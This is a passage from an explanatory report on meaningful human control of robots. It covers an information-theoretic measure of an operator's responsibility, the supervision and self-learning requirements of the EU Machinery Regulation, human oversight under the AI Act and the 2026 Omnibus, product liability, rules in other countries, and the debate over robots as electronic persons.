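where Z is the action that is finally carried out and Y is everything the automation measured, concluded and chose. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the action beforehand. H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once we know what the automation did. The model assumes no noise within the system, so the remaining uncertainty can come only from the person.

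Suppose a robot recommends "stop" in half of all cases and "go" in the other half. An operator has the final decision and reverses 2% of each kind. The final actions are still evenly split, so H(Z) is 1 bit. The rest of the calculation is

H(Z | Y) = −0.02 · log₂ 0.02 − 0.98 · log₂ 0.98 ≈ 0.113 + 0.028 ≈ 0.141 bits

Resp(Z) ≈ 0.141 / 1 ≈ 0.14

The operator's share is seven times as large as her rate of reversals, because rare, unpredictable reversals add a lot of uncertainty for their number. The same formula gives these results for other operators with evenly split advice:

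| What the operator does | Human share |
|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 |
| Reverses 1 case in 1,000, each time correctly | 0.01 |
| Reverses 2% of cases | 0.14 |
| Reverses 10% of cases | 0.47 |
| Ignores the advice and tosses a coin | 1 |
| Reverses every case | 0 |

The model measures influence, which is different from control. An operator who decides by tossing a coin gets the highest possible score, although she has no reason for her decisions. An operator who catches every error of a robot that is wrong once in 1,000 cases scores almost 0. An operator who reverses all of the robot's advice determines every outcome but scores 0, because anyone who knows the advice can predict what she will do.

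The score also depends on how much the robot's advice varies. If the robot recommends "go" in 99% of cases and the operator still reverses 2% of each kind of recommendation, her share rises from 0.14 to about 0.74. About two thirds of all stops now result from her reversals, whether or not those were good decisions.

Douer and Meyer claim less for the score than this criticism might suggest, since they assume only that meaningful control requires some causal responsibility. They apply the model to a weapon that classifies targets, and assume a rational operator who knows how good the automation is, which rules out tossing a coin. If the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, her share of causal responsibility falls below 20%. If it is more than three times as good, her share is close to zero. They conclude that simply demanding a human in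 the loop can be misleading.

This makes the model useful for finding crumple zones. If a company holds a supervisor fully responsible when her share is 0.01, the company should at least have to explain its decision. The score is much less useful for finding control by design, because the decisions of designers and programmers count as part of the automation. The welding robot has no operator to contribute anything. If its action never varies, H(Z) is also 0, and the formula has no defined value.

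The model also does not account for time and assumes that the behavior of people and machines is stable. A supervisor who has six seconds to reject a grasp gets the same score as one who has an hour, if their decisions have the same distribution. A company that uses the score should therefore also count correct reversals, incorrect reversals, and errors the operator let through.

### Can anyone test for tracking?

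Critics say that tracking is too vague to test. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that it depends on context and norms, and that somebody has to decide which reasons are relevant, whose they are, and how reliably the system must respond to them. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues expect the boundaries of the moral operating domain to remain blurred, partly because people disagree about morality.

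But once people have made these decisions, they can test much of the condition. A hospital that wants its delivery robot to give way to patients could stage 60 encounters with wheelchairs, beds and walking frames. If the robot gives way every time, its failure rate under those conditions is probably below 5%. The hospital should then repeat the runs without patients, to check that the robot is responding to patients and doesn't stop for every curtain as well. These tests can't settle whether the robot should give way as readily to a visitor as to a nurse running to an emergency. The hospital has to decide that, and people may reasonably disagree with its decision.

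Researchers have also asked people about their sense of control. After each automated trial, George and colleagues had drivers rate statements on a scale from 1 to 10, such as whether they had enough control and whether they felt responsible. Most of the statements corresponded to the properties proposed by Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues. Because the control people feel they have can differ from the control they actually have, George and colleagues compared the ratings with measurements of how people drove. A factory could similarly compare its supervisors' ratings with their record of catching planted errors.

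### Is control by design an excuse?

If control can be meaningful without live intervention, a company could send its supervisors home and claim that its engineers are in control. The debate over autonomous weapons included a similar dispute. Some authors insisted that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens, while Roorda argued that careful planning could be enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control doesn't require a person who is close to the action in space and time, but they doubt that existing procedures ensure commanders understand what they are deploying.

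Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition requires people who are able and motivated to prevent harm, so a signature from an engineer who left the company years ago isn't enough. In Baum and colleagues' approach, the agenda includes conditions for calling a human, which only help if someone answers. They present this approach as an addition to live intervention.

Still, neither tracking nor tracing explicitly requires someone to be available while the robot is working, which is a weakness because designers can't foresee everything. How much this matters depends on the error. A person with a button is usually too slow to prevent a collision, so requiring one for that purpose would mainly create a crumple zone. But a hospital with nobody available to call back a robot carrying the wrong medicines has given up control it could have kept.

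*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) divides the work in a similar way for swarms of robots in disaster response. The swarm may search, map and detect hazards by itself, while people keep authority over rescue priorities, acceptable risks to responders and exceptional cases. The paper doesn't assume that human judgement is always better than the machine's. A similar division seems right for industrial robots, though a company would have to identify which decisions need a person before reducing staff.

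### Command or certification instead

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the idea of control with "command", in which a person sets the purpose, the acceptable risk and the desired outcome, and leaves the method to the subordinate. It argues that "control" implies micromanaging machines with little autonomy. The paper's setting is military, but a shift leader who tells a fleet of warehouse robots which orders are urgent does much the same.

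The criticism applies to control in the narrow sense of steering or approving each action, but not to tracking and tracing, which let people exercise control through goals and limits set in advance. Command also depends on a subordinate who understands what the commander wants. As Baum and colleagues point out, a manager can ask an employee whether they see why something matters, and correct a misunderstanding in conversation. An AI agent has no professional upbringing, and a conversation may not change how it behaves. Hepworth and colleagues themselves answer "yes and no" to whether machines can meet several of the principles of command.

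Calvert describes an argument by Cummings (2019) that people make mistakes when they work with automation, and that machines should be certified to take on the various tasks they do better than people. This is clearly right for a safety scanner, since nobody would want a person to do its job. Calvert replies that certification is part of meaningful human control, because the certifier is one of the people to whom responsibility can be traced.

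That is true only if the certifier understands the system well enough to answer for the approval. Calvert also cites Skeete (2021), who notes that engineers lack established methods for testing such systems rigorously and have trouble predicting how they will perform in changing surroundings. A certificate also applies only to the tested version. Whenever the owner loads a new model, someone who understands what has changed has to decide whether the certificate still holds, and that person needs the authority to keep the robot switched off.

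## What does the law now require of human supervision?

In the European Union (EU), manufacturers assess most machines themselves and vouch for their safety with the CE mark. On 20 January 2027, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will replace the 2006 directive that sets the rules behind that mark. (Some copies still show 14 January, which the EU later corrected.) Unlike the directive, which each member state had to turn into national law, the regulation binds companies directly.

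As Mahler points out, the word "robot" has no function in the Regulation. But nearly every robot is legally a machine, because it has linked parts, a drive and at least one part that moves. The Regulation excludes weapons, most road vehicles and tractors, many household appliances, and machines built for temporary use in research laboratories. A hospital's cleaning robot therefore has to comply, while a robotic vacuum cleaner for the home generally doesn't.

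### Who has to comply

The duties fall mainly on manufacturers, importers and distributors, not on the companies that use the machines. However, a factory that builds a robot cell for its own use counts as a manufacturer, and anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine takes on a manufacturer's duties. The consolidated text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), defines this as a physical or digital change that meets three conditions:

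1. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
2. It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
3. The machine then needs new guards or protective devices that involve changing its safety control system, or extra measures to keep it stable or mechanically strong.

Whoever makes such a change must reassess the machine. The third condition matters a lot for a robot whose owner can replace the controller overnight. A new picking model that swings the arm faster might meet this condition if the cell then needs another scanner. The new model probably doesn't meet it if the owner only has to set the existing scanner to a longer distance. If the manufacturer planned for new models, its original risk assessment should already have covered them.

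### What a remote supervisor must see and be able to do

The Regulation defines a supervisor's role only for autonomous mobile machinery, such as a driverless warehouse truck. These machines have an autonomous mode in which they carry out all their essential safety functions without permanent interaction with an operator. A picking arm bolted to the floor doesn't qualify, even if a person in another building handles the cases it can't.

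Where relevant, such a machine must have a "supervisory function", a device through which a person can watch it from a distance, though not permanently, and give it limited orders. Section 3.2.4 of Annex III sets out the details:

| Point | Requirement |
|---|---|
| What the supervisor must be able to see | A complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning |
| When the machine must alert the supervisor | When an unforeseen or dangerous situation exists or is about to arise and needs intervention |
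| What the supervisor can order | Stop, start, or move to a safe position and a safe state |
| When the supervisor can order it | Only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and its protective devices are working |
| What happens if the function is off | The machine cannot operate |

The device has to be on whenever the machine works, but the supervisor doesn't have to watch it all the time. Section 3.2.4 sets no maximum number of machines per supervisor, no response time and no level of training. The requirement for a "complete and accurate" view may indirectly limit fleet size, since it is hard to see how one person could have such a view of several hundred trucks. But a manufacturer could argue that the screen offers a complete view of whichever truck the supervisor selects.

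The Regulation requires alerts even about unforeseen situations, but a machine can report only the problems it detects. A delivery robot that takes a tray to the wrong ward would probably report a normal trip.

A supervisor may give only a few orders, such as stopping a truck or sending it somewhere safe, and may not steer it around a fallen pallet. Somebody who guides a machine by remote control seems to fit the Regulation's definition of a "driver" instead, and different rules apply. A remote-controlled machine must stop automatically if the driver loses control, it receives a stop signal, it detects a fault in a safety-related part, or no validation signal arrives within a set time. A company whose supervisors sometimes take over the steering would therefore need a machine that meets both sets of rules and makes clear which mode it is in.

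One condition is badly worded. Read literally, it would prevent a supervisor whose camera picture has frozen from even ordering a stop, because she can no longer see the working area. That can hardly be the intention, since other provisions forbid anything that impedes stopping and require that a lost connection not lead to a hazard. The sensible solution is for the machine to stop by itself when the picture fails.

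Manufacturers also have to work out how to show that they comply. In *Safety and Highly Automated Machinery*, de Koning (2025) summarises her doctoral research on off-road machines, such as those used in mines, forests and fields. She finds that the new rules have in some ways made safe automation harder to achieve, because it remains unclear which standards these machines should meet and to what extent. She lists algorithm failures, data-dependent behaviour and the limits of formal verification among the areas where compliance is difficult.

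De Koning proposes five "levels of controllability", based on how well the machine perceives a hazard and how well it can respond, given how fast people react. These levels would account for time, which section 3.2.4 does not. If a machine can't detect a hazard that becomes dangerous within two seconds, a remote supervisor is not an adequate safeguard, however good their view. She acknowledges that it is not yet known how effective the method is for designing safe machines.

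### Safety functions that work without the supervisor

The control system of an autonomous mobile machine must perform the safety functions by itself, even when a supervisor has ordered the action. If a remote supervisor restarts a stalled truck without noticing a mechanic kneeling beside it, the truck must still protect the mechanic, so the order doesn't override the sensors. The machine must also work in an enclosed zone surrounded by guards or protective devices, carry devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles, or do both if the risk assessment calls for it.

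This is the right way to divide the work, given how far a robot can move while a person hesitates for a second. The mechanic still needs to be able to lock the power off. The Regulation requires machines to have devices that isolate them from their energy sources, and these must be lockable wherever reconnection could endanger someone.

Emergency stops must be available in every operating mode, but only as a backup to other safeguards. A manufacturer may leave one out if it wouldn't reduce the risk, either because it wouldn't shorten the stopping time or because it wouldn't allow the special measures that the risk requires. An emergency stop must not create additional risks, but it may trigger safeguarding movements. Cutting the power makes a two-legged humanoid fall, so a button that makes the robot crouch first would fit these rules better than using the exception to leave the button out.

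Some provisions on ergonomics closely resemble Bainbridge's arguments. Designers of any machine must reduce the operator's fatigue and stress as far as possible, for instance by avoiding machine-determined work rates and monitoring that requires lengthy concentration. They must also limit the need for operators to intervene, and make any unavoidable intervention easy and safe. A manufacturer who does all this well will build a robot that seldom needs intervention, but section 3.2.4 doesn't address how the robot's supervisor is supposed to stay in practice.

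### Limits on robots that learn

The Regulation doesn't use the term "artificial intelligence" for learning machines. It refers to "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" in machines designed to work with varying levels of autonomy. Section 1.2.1 of Annex III sets three special requirements for their control systems:

- They must not cause the machine to act beyond its defined task and movement space.
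- They must allow for recording data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems, and the data must remain available for a year.
- It must be possible at all times to correct the machine so that it stays inherently safe.

How much the first requirement restricts a robot depends on how narrowly the manufacturer defines the task. An arm that lifts a screwdriver out of the bin has gone beyond its task if the task is "pick soft bags", but not if it is "empty the bin". The limit on movement space is much easier to enforce, because a simple safety controller can check it.

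The manufacturer's risk assessment sets the limits of the safety functions for all machines. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazard, even during a learning phase. A warehouse truck may therefore learn a quicker route but may not learn to pass closer to people.

The record-keeping rules would help only some investigators. Besides the one-year data, machines must keep a log of interventions and uploaded versions of safety software for five years after each upload. Both records are kept only to show a national authority, on a reasoned request, that the machine complies. The rules give no access to an injured worker, a researcher or the company's own safety committee. The records also concern safety software, so they needn't include the commands of a picking model that only does the robot's ordinary work.

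Where relevant, a self-evolving machine must also communicate to operators, in a comprehensible way, what it is going to do and why. For a learned controller, the reason is harder to give than the planned action. An explanation generated by a second model may sound convincing but have little to do with what produced the movement.

Mahler describes the Machinery Regulation as a limited and conservative response to the European Parliament, which in 2017 called for a much broader law on smart robots. The Parliament held that people and robots can work together only if the robot is predictable and people can direct it. The Regulation covers these qualities as far as they affect safety. Mahler considers safety a reasonable place to start, but not enough for robots that work among patients and the public.

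### Does a frozen model evolve?

For some products, a manufacturer can't rely on its own assessment and must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to check conformity. Part A of Annex I lists these products, which include safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions. They also include machines with such systems built in, though the outside check covers only those systems. If the component already passed a check when it was sold separately, the machine doesn't need another one just because it contains that component.

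Engineers freeze the parameters of most industrial machine-learning models before sale, so the models stop learning and handle the same image in the same way until someone loads a new version. The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so lawyers and engineers disagree about whether a frozen model qualifies.

Intertek's *Embracing a safety-first approach that addresses the inherent complexities of AI systems* (2025) argues that it does, because the behaviour came from learning, whenever that learning took place. A frozen network is still hard to predict and doesn't follow rules that a programmer wrote. Intertek sells testing and compliance services, so it benefits if more products need testing, and its article cites no authority for the interpretation.

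The wording supports arguments both for and against exempting a frozen network from the outside check. Recital 55, in the preamble, excludes software that is "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions". A frozen network can no longer learn, so it fits the first half of that description, but nobody programmed it in the ordinary sense, so it may not fit the second. Recital 54 justifies the outside check on the grounds of data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity, and a frozen network certainly depends on data and is opaque.

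Other wording in the Regulation supports the narrow reading. It refers to hazards that arise during a machine's lifecycle from an "intended evolution" of its behaviour, which suggests a machine that changes after the sale. Mahler's example of self-learning also supports this reading, since it describes a robot that gets better at avoiding obstacles from its own past encounters. The narrow reading is closer to the ordinary meaning of "self-evolving", but the stated reasons for the check favour the broad one. Until a court or the European Commission settles which reading is correct, a manufacturer who freezes a safety-critical model and skips the notified body takes a legal risk.

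The dispute may matter less for cameras that detect people. Part B of Annex I lists protective devices designed to detect people, whether or not they learn. Manufacturers may assess these devices without an outside body only if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. According to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows European workplace safety, no harmonised standards on AI are available yet under the Regulation. A frozen vision model that stops a robot arm when someone approaches may therefore need an outside check however the dispute is resolved.

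### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, deals with supervision more directly. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. "Human oversight" is the legal term for these arrangements, and they have to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

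- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene or halt it in a safe state, with a stop button or a similar procedure.

Article 14 of the AI Act goes further than section 3.2.4 of the Machinery Regulation, which gives a supervisor information and three possible orders. Article 14 also covers the supervisor's understanding of the system, and it isn't limited to mobile machines. It comes fairly close to meaningful human control, although a system can satisfy it without anyone having accepted responsibility for the outcome.

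Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product or a product's safety component, and the law on that product requires a third-party assessment. The dispute about frozen models therefore also affects human oversight. If a frozen safety model doesn't need a third-party assessment, it isn't high-risk under Article 6(1), and nobody has to design it for human oversight under Article 14.

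Most picking models won't count as safety components under either of the AI Act's tests. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, specifies that a component fulfils a safety function if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A system used only for automation, convenience, performance or quality control, in ways unrelated to safety, is not a safety component. But a system whose failure would endanger health and safety is one, whatever its main purpose.

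A picking model behind an independent safety controller is therefore probably not a safety component, because the controller limits the harm the model's mistakes can do to people. If the model itself set how close the arm may come to someone, its failure would endanger that person, and the model would qualify as a safety component. The law thus gives manufacturers a reason to keep the safety layer separate, in addition to it being good engineering.

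In a typical factory cell, the duty to provide for human oversight would apply to the camera that detects people and not to the model that decides what to pick. This is rather odd, because a person has time to correct a wrong pick but not a failure to detect someone. Oversight of the camera is still useful over longer periods. For example, a supervisor who learns that it misses people in dark clothing can take the robot out of service until the camera is fixed.

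### What the Omnibus changed

Before July 2026, a robot with a high-risk safety component would have come under both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. The Omnibus, now Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July and ended most of this overlap by moving machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. Products in Section A must meet the Act's high-risk requirements directly. For high-risk systems in Section B products, only Article 6(1), an article on testing in real conditions and the final provisions apply at first. The articles on supervised test environments also apply once the product's own law has incorporated the high-risk requirements.

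The requirements themselves are supposed to return through the Machinery Regulation. The Commission has to add them to Annex III by delegated act, a form of legislation that it adopts itself and that the European Parliament or the Council can block. The new requirements must reflect Section 2 of Chapter III of the AI Act, which includes Article 14, as well as four other articles:

- Article 17 on quality management;
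- Article 19 on automatic logs;
- Article 72 on monitoring products after sale;
- Article 73 on reporting serious incidents.

They must apply by 2 August 2028, when the high-risk rules start to apply directly to products still in Section A. Between January 2027 and August 2028, the Machinery Regulation's own provisions will govern supervision of robots with learned safety components. Those provisions include the supervisory function, but nothing as broad as Article 14.

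The delegated act was still to come when EUROGIP described the change on 6 August 2026. EUROGIP notes that the stated aim is to reorganise the obligations, not remove them, but that the effect will depend on what the act contains. The word "reflect" leaves the Commission some room to either copy the list in Article 14 almost word for word or write something specific to machines, such as how quickly a robot must respond to an order to stop. The second option would be more useful to designers, provided it still required overseers to understand the system.

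If a high-risk system complies with harmonised standards under the AI Act, the law presumes that it also meets the corresponding requirements of the Machinery Regulation. This presumption applies until standards written for the Machinery Regulation replace the AI Act standards.

### Does anyone still have to appoint a competent overseer?

Designing a robot for oversight achieves little if the person supervising it is untrained. Article 26 of the AI Act addresses this by requiring deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. Deployers must also monitor the system and, if they are employers, tell affected workers and their representatives about it before putting it into use.

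This duty appears to have lapsed for AI in machinery. Article 26 is not among the provisions that still apply to Section B products. It is in Section 3 of Chapter III, and the European Union's list of what the delegated acts must reflect contains only Section 2 and the four articles above. If so, factories never had to comply with the duty, because the high-risk rules for machinery had not yet started to apply when the Omnibus took effect.

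The omission has a certain logic, because Annex III of the Machinery Regulation covers the design and construction of machines, and a duty on their users would be awkward there. But oversight needs both a suitable system and a competent person, and while a manufacturer may have to build a system that such a person can oversee, this legislation doesn't require anyone to provide the person.

Other laws fill part of the gap, though none is as specific as Article 26, particularly on a supervisor's authority. EU law on health and safety at work requires employers to train workers for their jobs and inform them about the equipment they use. Article 5 of the Machinery Regulation also lets member states set their own rules to protect people who install or use machines, as long as these don't require changes that conflict with the Regulation. A government could therefore require trained supervisors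 with authority to stop the robots. Manufacturers must also include instructions for training operators where necessary, so an employer can at least learn what the supervisor should know.

The duty to assign competent overseers still applies to some other systems. Medical devices remain in Section A, so a hospital whose surgical robot contains high-risk AI will have to assign such overseers from 2 August 2028. The Commission may limit Article 14 for these products where their own safety law gives equivalent protection, but it can't use this power to limit Article 26. Software that allocates tasks to workers according to their behaviour, or monitors and evaluates their performance, is high-risk on separate grounds. From 2 December 2027, Article 26 will apply to companies that use it. A warehouse might therefore need a competent overseer for the software that ranks its packers but not, under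 the AI Act, for the safety system of the robot beside them.

Article 4 of the AI Act, as amended, requires companies to take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level. Read literally, the article applies to an ordinary picking model but not to a high-risk safety system in the same machine, because it isn't among the provisions kept for Section B.

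### Who pays when supervision fails

Besides safety rules on what a company may sell, the law has liability rules that determine who pays after an injury. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It lets an injured person claim compensation from the manufacturer of a defective product without proving that anyone was careless. The person still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage.

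Software, including AI, now counts as a product. A court judging whether a product is defective must consider any ability it has to keep learning after it is sold. A manufacturer also remains liable for defects caused by updates under its control, even if the robot was safe when it left the factory. Anyone else who substantially modifies the robot outside the manufacturer's control becomes liable as a manufacturer.

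Claims will also be easier to prove. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence once the injured person has made a plausible case, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer doesn't comply. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. This should help in cases involving a learned controller, where even the manufacturer may not know why the arm moved. It is less clear whether a court could demand the safety records that the Machinery Regulation reserves "exclusively" for authorities.

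The Directive also offers some protection against moral crumple zones. Suppose a defective mobile robot hits a visitor, and a supervisor could have stopped it but reacted too late. The supervisor's mistake doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the visitor, although the manufacturer may try to recover part of the money under national law. The injured person's own fault can reduce or eliminate that liability, so a worker who climbs over a fence to free a jammed part, as Urada did, may receive less compensation or none.

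The Directive is of little use against a company that used a sound robot badly, for instance by giving one supervisor far too many machines. In such cases, an injured person usually has to prove fault under national law or rely on the national system of compensation for work injuries. The Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have made some fault claims easier. If the user of a high-risk system had failed to monitor it according to the instructions, or to interrupt it when necessary, the proposal would have allowed courts to presume that this failure caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Article 26 is also gone for machinery, so injured people can rely on neither its specific duty nor a presumption that breaching it caused the harmful output.

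### The United States, China, Japan and South Korea

The United States relies more on employers' duties and less on product rules. OSHA has no robot-specific standard. It applies general rules, such as those on guarding machines and locking out their power during maintenance, and the "general duty clause" of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970. The clause requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. The national robot standard, ANSI/A3 R15.06, adopts the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 and is voluntary, though OSHA can cite such standards as evidence that an industry recognises a hazard.

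An American employer therefore can't defend an understaffed control room simply by showing that the robot complied with a standard when it was sold. But OSHA would have to show that the staffing created a recognised hazard of serious harm and that a feasible remedy existed. That would be difficult while there is so little agreement on how many robots one person can supervise. OSHA would have no grounds to act if a supervisor missed only picking errors that endangered no one.

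China's Work Safety Law also places duties on the company that uses the equipment. Before introducing new technology or equipment, the company has to understand its safety characteristics, take effective protective measures and give workers special safety training. These duties are closer to Article 26 than anything in the EU's Machinery Regulation is, although the Chinese law doesn't mention authority to overrule a machine. China's work on humanoids has so far mostly produced standards. Those with the prefix GB/T, such as the one on robot vision, are recommended national standards, which companies have to follow only if a law or contract makes them binding.

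Japan has had specific rules for industrial robots since the 1980s. Its Ordinance on Industrial Safety and Health requires employers to put up a fence or take equivalent measures where a working robot could endanger people. In 2013 the labour ministry clarified that people and robots may share a space without a fence if a risk assessment shows that contact poses no danger, or if the robot and its installation meet the relevant ISO standards. Employers must also give special training to people who teach, inspect or repair robots, including those who operate the controls while a colleague does such work. The training requirement therefore covers the kind of colleague whose ignorance of the controls had such serious consequences in Urada's case, but it doesn't clearly cover a remote supervisor who only handles exceptions and never works alongside anyone near the arm.

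South Korea has similar workplace rules, which usually require a fence at least 1.8 metres high but make exceptions for robots that meet recognised safety standards. It also has a general AI law, the AI Basic Act, which since 22 January 2026 has required companies that provide "high-impact" AI to arrange for people to manage and supervise it. The law's list of high-impact fields includes medical devices, energy and transport, but not ordinary manufacturing. This requirement could therefore apply to an AI-controlled surgical robot, while a learned controller that packs boxes would normally be subject only to the workplace rules.

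## Do autonomous machines need new rules?

The ordinary rules for machines should be enough for a box-packing robot if it is just another machine. In 2021 the European Commission concluded that those rules had gaps and proposed what became the Machinery Regulation. Many of those it consulted had seen little need for change, and people still disagree about how much of the new law was necessary.

### What the old rules left out

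The Commission's reasons, together with a point about blame from the debate on liability, make up the usual case for new rules:

1. Lawmakers wrote the old rules for machines with a driver or operator, and some machines now have neither.
2. A machine's behaviour can change after it is sold, through software updates or learning.
3. Manufacturers can't test a learned system in every situation, so they can't fully assess its risks before selling it.
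4. When such a machine injures someone, there may be nobody who is clearly at fault.
5. The old rules therefore leave some risks uncovered, and lawmakers need to add new ones.

The point about drivers is the best supported. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) explains that the 2006 Machinery Directive provided for a driver who rides on the machine, walks with it or guides it by remote control. The directive set no requirements for machines without a driver. A driverless warehouse truck still needed a risk assessment, but no rule specified what a person watching it from another room had to be able to see or do. This gap is a good reason to add rules for vehicles that used to have drivers, but it has little bearing on fixed robot arms, which never had drivers.

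The Commission was also concerned that software updates could change how a machine behaves after its sale. Some of the national authorities it consulted wanted a new safety assessment and a new CE mark whenever an update affected safety in a way the manufacturer hadn't foreseen. Robots' behavior already changed after their sale long before they had learned controllers, because integrators taught them new paths. But teaching a path usually requires someone to stand near the arm and watch the result, while a company can load a new model into fifty arms overnight with nobody watching.

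Manufacturers often don't need to test a learned controller on every possible heap of parts, which would be impossible. If a separate safety controller limits the arm's speed and reach, the manufacturer can assume that the picking model might command any movement, and check that even the worst one would be tolerable. This doesn't work when the learned software is itself the protection, as with a camera that has to recognise people. Incomplete testing is therefore a strong argument for special rules on learned safety functions, but a weaker one for special rules on picking.

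The point about fault comes from the European Parliament's resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), which held that traditional liability rules would not suffice for robots that make autonomous decisions, because the rules wouldn't identify who has to pay. This is the responsibility gap applied to the law, where it is less convincing because courts can order someone to pay without finding anyone at fault, as they do with manufacturers of defective products. *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), an independent report for the Commission by the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, concluded that existing national rules gave victims at least basic protection. The group was more concerned that the cost might fall on the wrong party and that victims would struggle to prove their case. An injured worker, for example, can usually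 find someone to sue but may not be able to find out why the robot's arm moved.

These premises support several specific amendments better than they support a separate body of law for robots.

### The case for leaving the law alone

Opponents of new rules argue that a robot is a product like any other. EU product law generally sets the level of safety required and lets manufacturers choose how to achieve it, which they usually do by following a technical standard. The Commission calls this approach technology-neutral. A rule that a machine must not crush anyone applies equally whether the machine follows a taught path or is controlled by a neural network. Standards can also change without a new law, as the safety standard for industrial robots did in 2025.

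Most of the stakeholders the Commission consulted thought the old directive took sufficient account of innovation. The Commission considered leaving the law unchanged while updating the official guide to it and asking standards bodies to deal with the new risks. It rejected this option because it didn't expect these measures to solve the problems effectively.

The Machinery Regulation shows why rules that refer to a particular technology can be a mistake. Its special requirements for "self-evolving" behaviour led to the dispute over whether they cover a model that stopped learning before it was sold. Lawmakers could have avoided this by regulating any safety function whose output engineers can't trace to rules they can inspect, regardless of whether or when it learned.

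But a law that is neutral about technology can still depend on assumptions about people. For example, a rule that requires certain controls for the driver doesn't protect anyone if there is no driver. Technological neutrality is a reason to write rules about results, such as how quickly somebody must be able to halt a vehicle, rather than to have no rules.

### Robots as electronic persons

In the 2017 resolution, the European Parliament wanted a common definition of smart robots, a register of advanced ones and possibly a European agency to oversee the field. It considered it essential that humans control intelligent machines "at all times". It also asked the Commission to study six options for dealing with damage caused by robots, most of which concerned compulsory insurance and compensation funds. The last and boldest option was a long-term idea to treat at least the most advanced autonomous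 robots as "electronic persons", which would themselves have to pay for any damage they cause.

A legal person is anyone or anything that can hold property, owe money and be sued in its own name, such as a company. Under this option, a worker injured by a robot might sue the robot. In the same resolution, however, the Parliament said that responsibility must lie with a human, at least for the time being.

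In March 2018 Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois, wrote an open letter asking the Commission to reject the idea. More than 150 experts had signed it by April, according to Cuddy's *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU* (2018), and 257 by June, according to RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018), whose writer was a signatory. The signatories called electronic personality "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic". They thought the Parliament had "a superficial understanding" of how unpredictable robots are and how they learn, as quoted in The Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction*.

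They also argued that neither existing kind of legal person was a suitable model. If a robot had the status of a human being, it might acquire rights, for instance to pay or citizenship, which would conflict with human rights law. A company has people who represent and direct it, but according to the letter, which Gizmodo quotes, a robot does not.

These arguments are not decisive. Lawmakers can let an entity owe money without making it a citizen, as they do with companies, and they could appoint a human trustee to represent a robot. A better objection is that a robot has no money. Inside Privacy's *Commission Expert Group Report on Liability for Emerging Digital Technologies* mentions that legal personality would require giving the system its own funds. Suppose a robot injures a worker, the damages are €200,000 and the robot's fund contains €50,000. If only the robot is liable, the worker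 loses €150,000. If the manufacturer or owner must cover the rest, or insure the robot for the full amount, the worker gets the money, but making that company liable would achieve the same thing without an electronic person. The robot ethicist Kate Darling also told Gizmodo that personhood would create the wrong incentives for manufacturers, presumably because they would have less to lose by selling a dangerous robot.

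It was unclear whether the EU had the power to do this. At a seminar in Utrecht that RENFORCE Blog describes, Sybe de Vries suggested that the EU might be able to rely on its internal market powers, but creating a wholly new civil law regime that way would be difficult. Other speakers pointed out that it was still possible to trace human involvement in what robots did.

In 2019 the Expert Group found it unnecessary to give autonomous systems legal personality, since existing people or organisations could and should answer for the harm. *The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, a critical assessment, objects to this "radical exclusion of electronic personhood". But the European Parliament also changed course. Its *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) states that AI systems don't need legal personality, because the harm they do is nearly always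 the result of someone building, deploying or interfering with them. It asked for adjustments to the liability rules instead of a complete revision. These adjustments included strict liability (liability without fault) for operators of high-risk autonomous systems.

The comprehensive law on robots never came either. According to Mahler, the Commission responded piecemeal, with the AI Act and updates to existing laws such as the machinery rules. This was probably better for safety, because a surgical robot and a robotic warehouse truck have little in common. But it meant that several EU laws could apply to the same machine, and this overlap became the subject of the next dispute.

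### Taking machinery out of the AI Act

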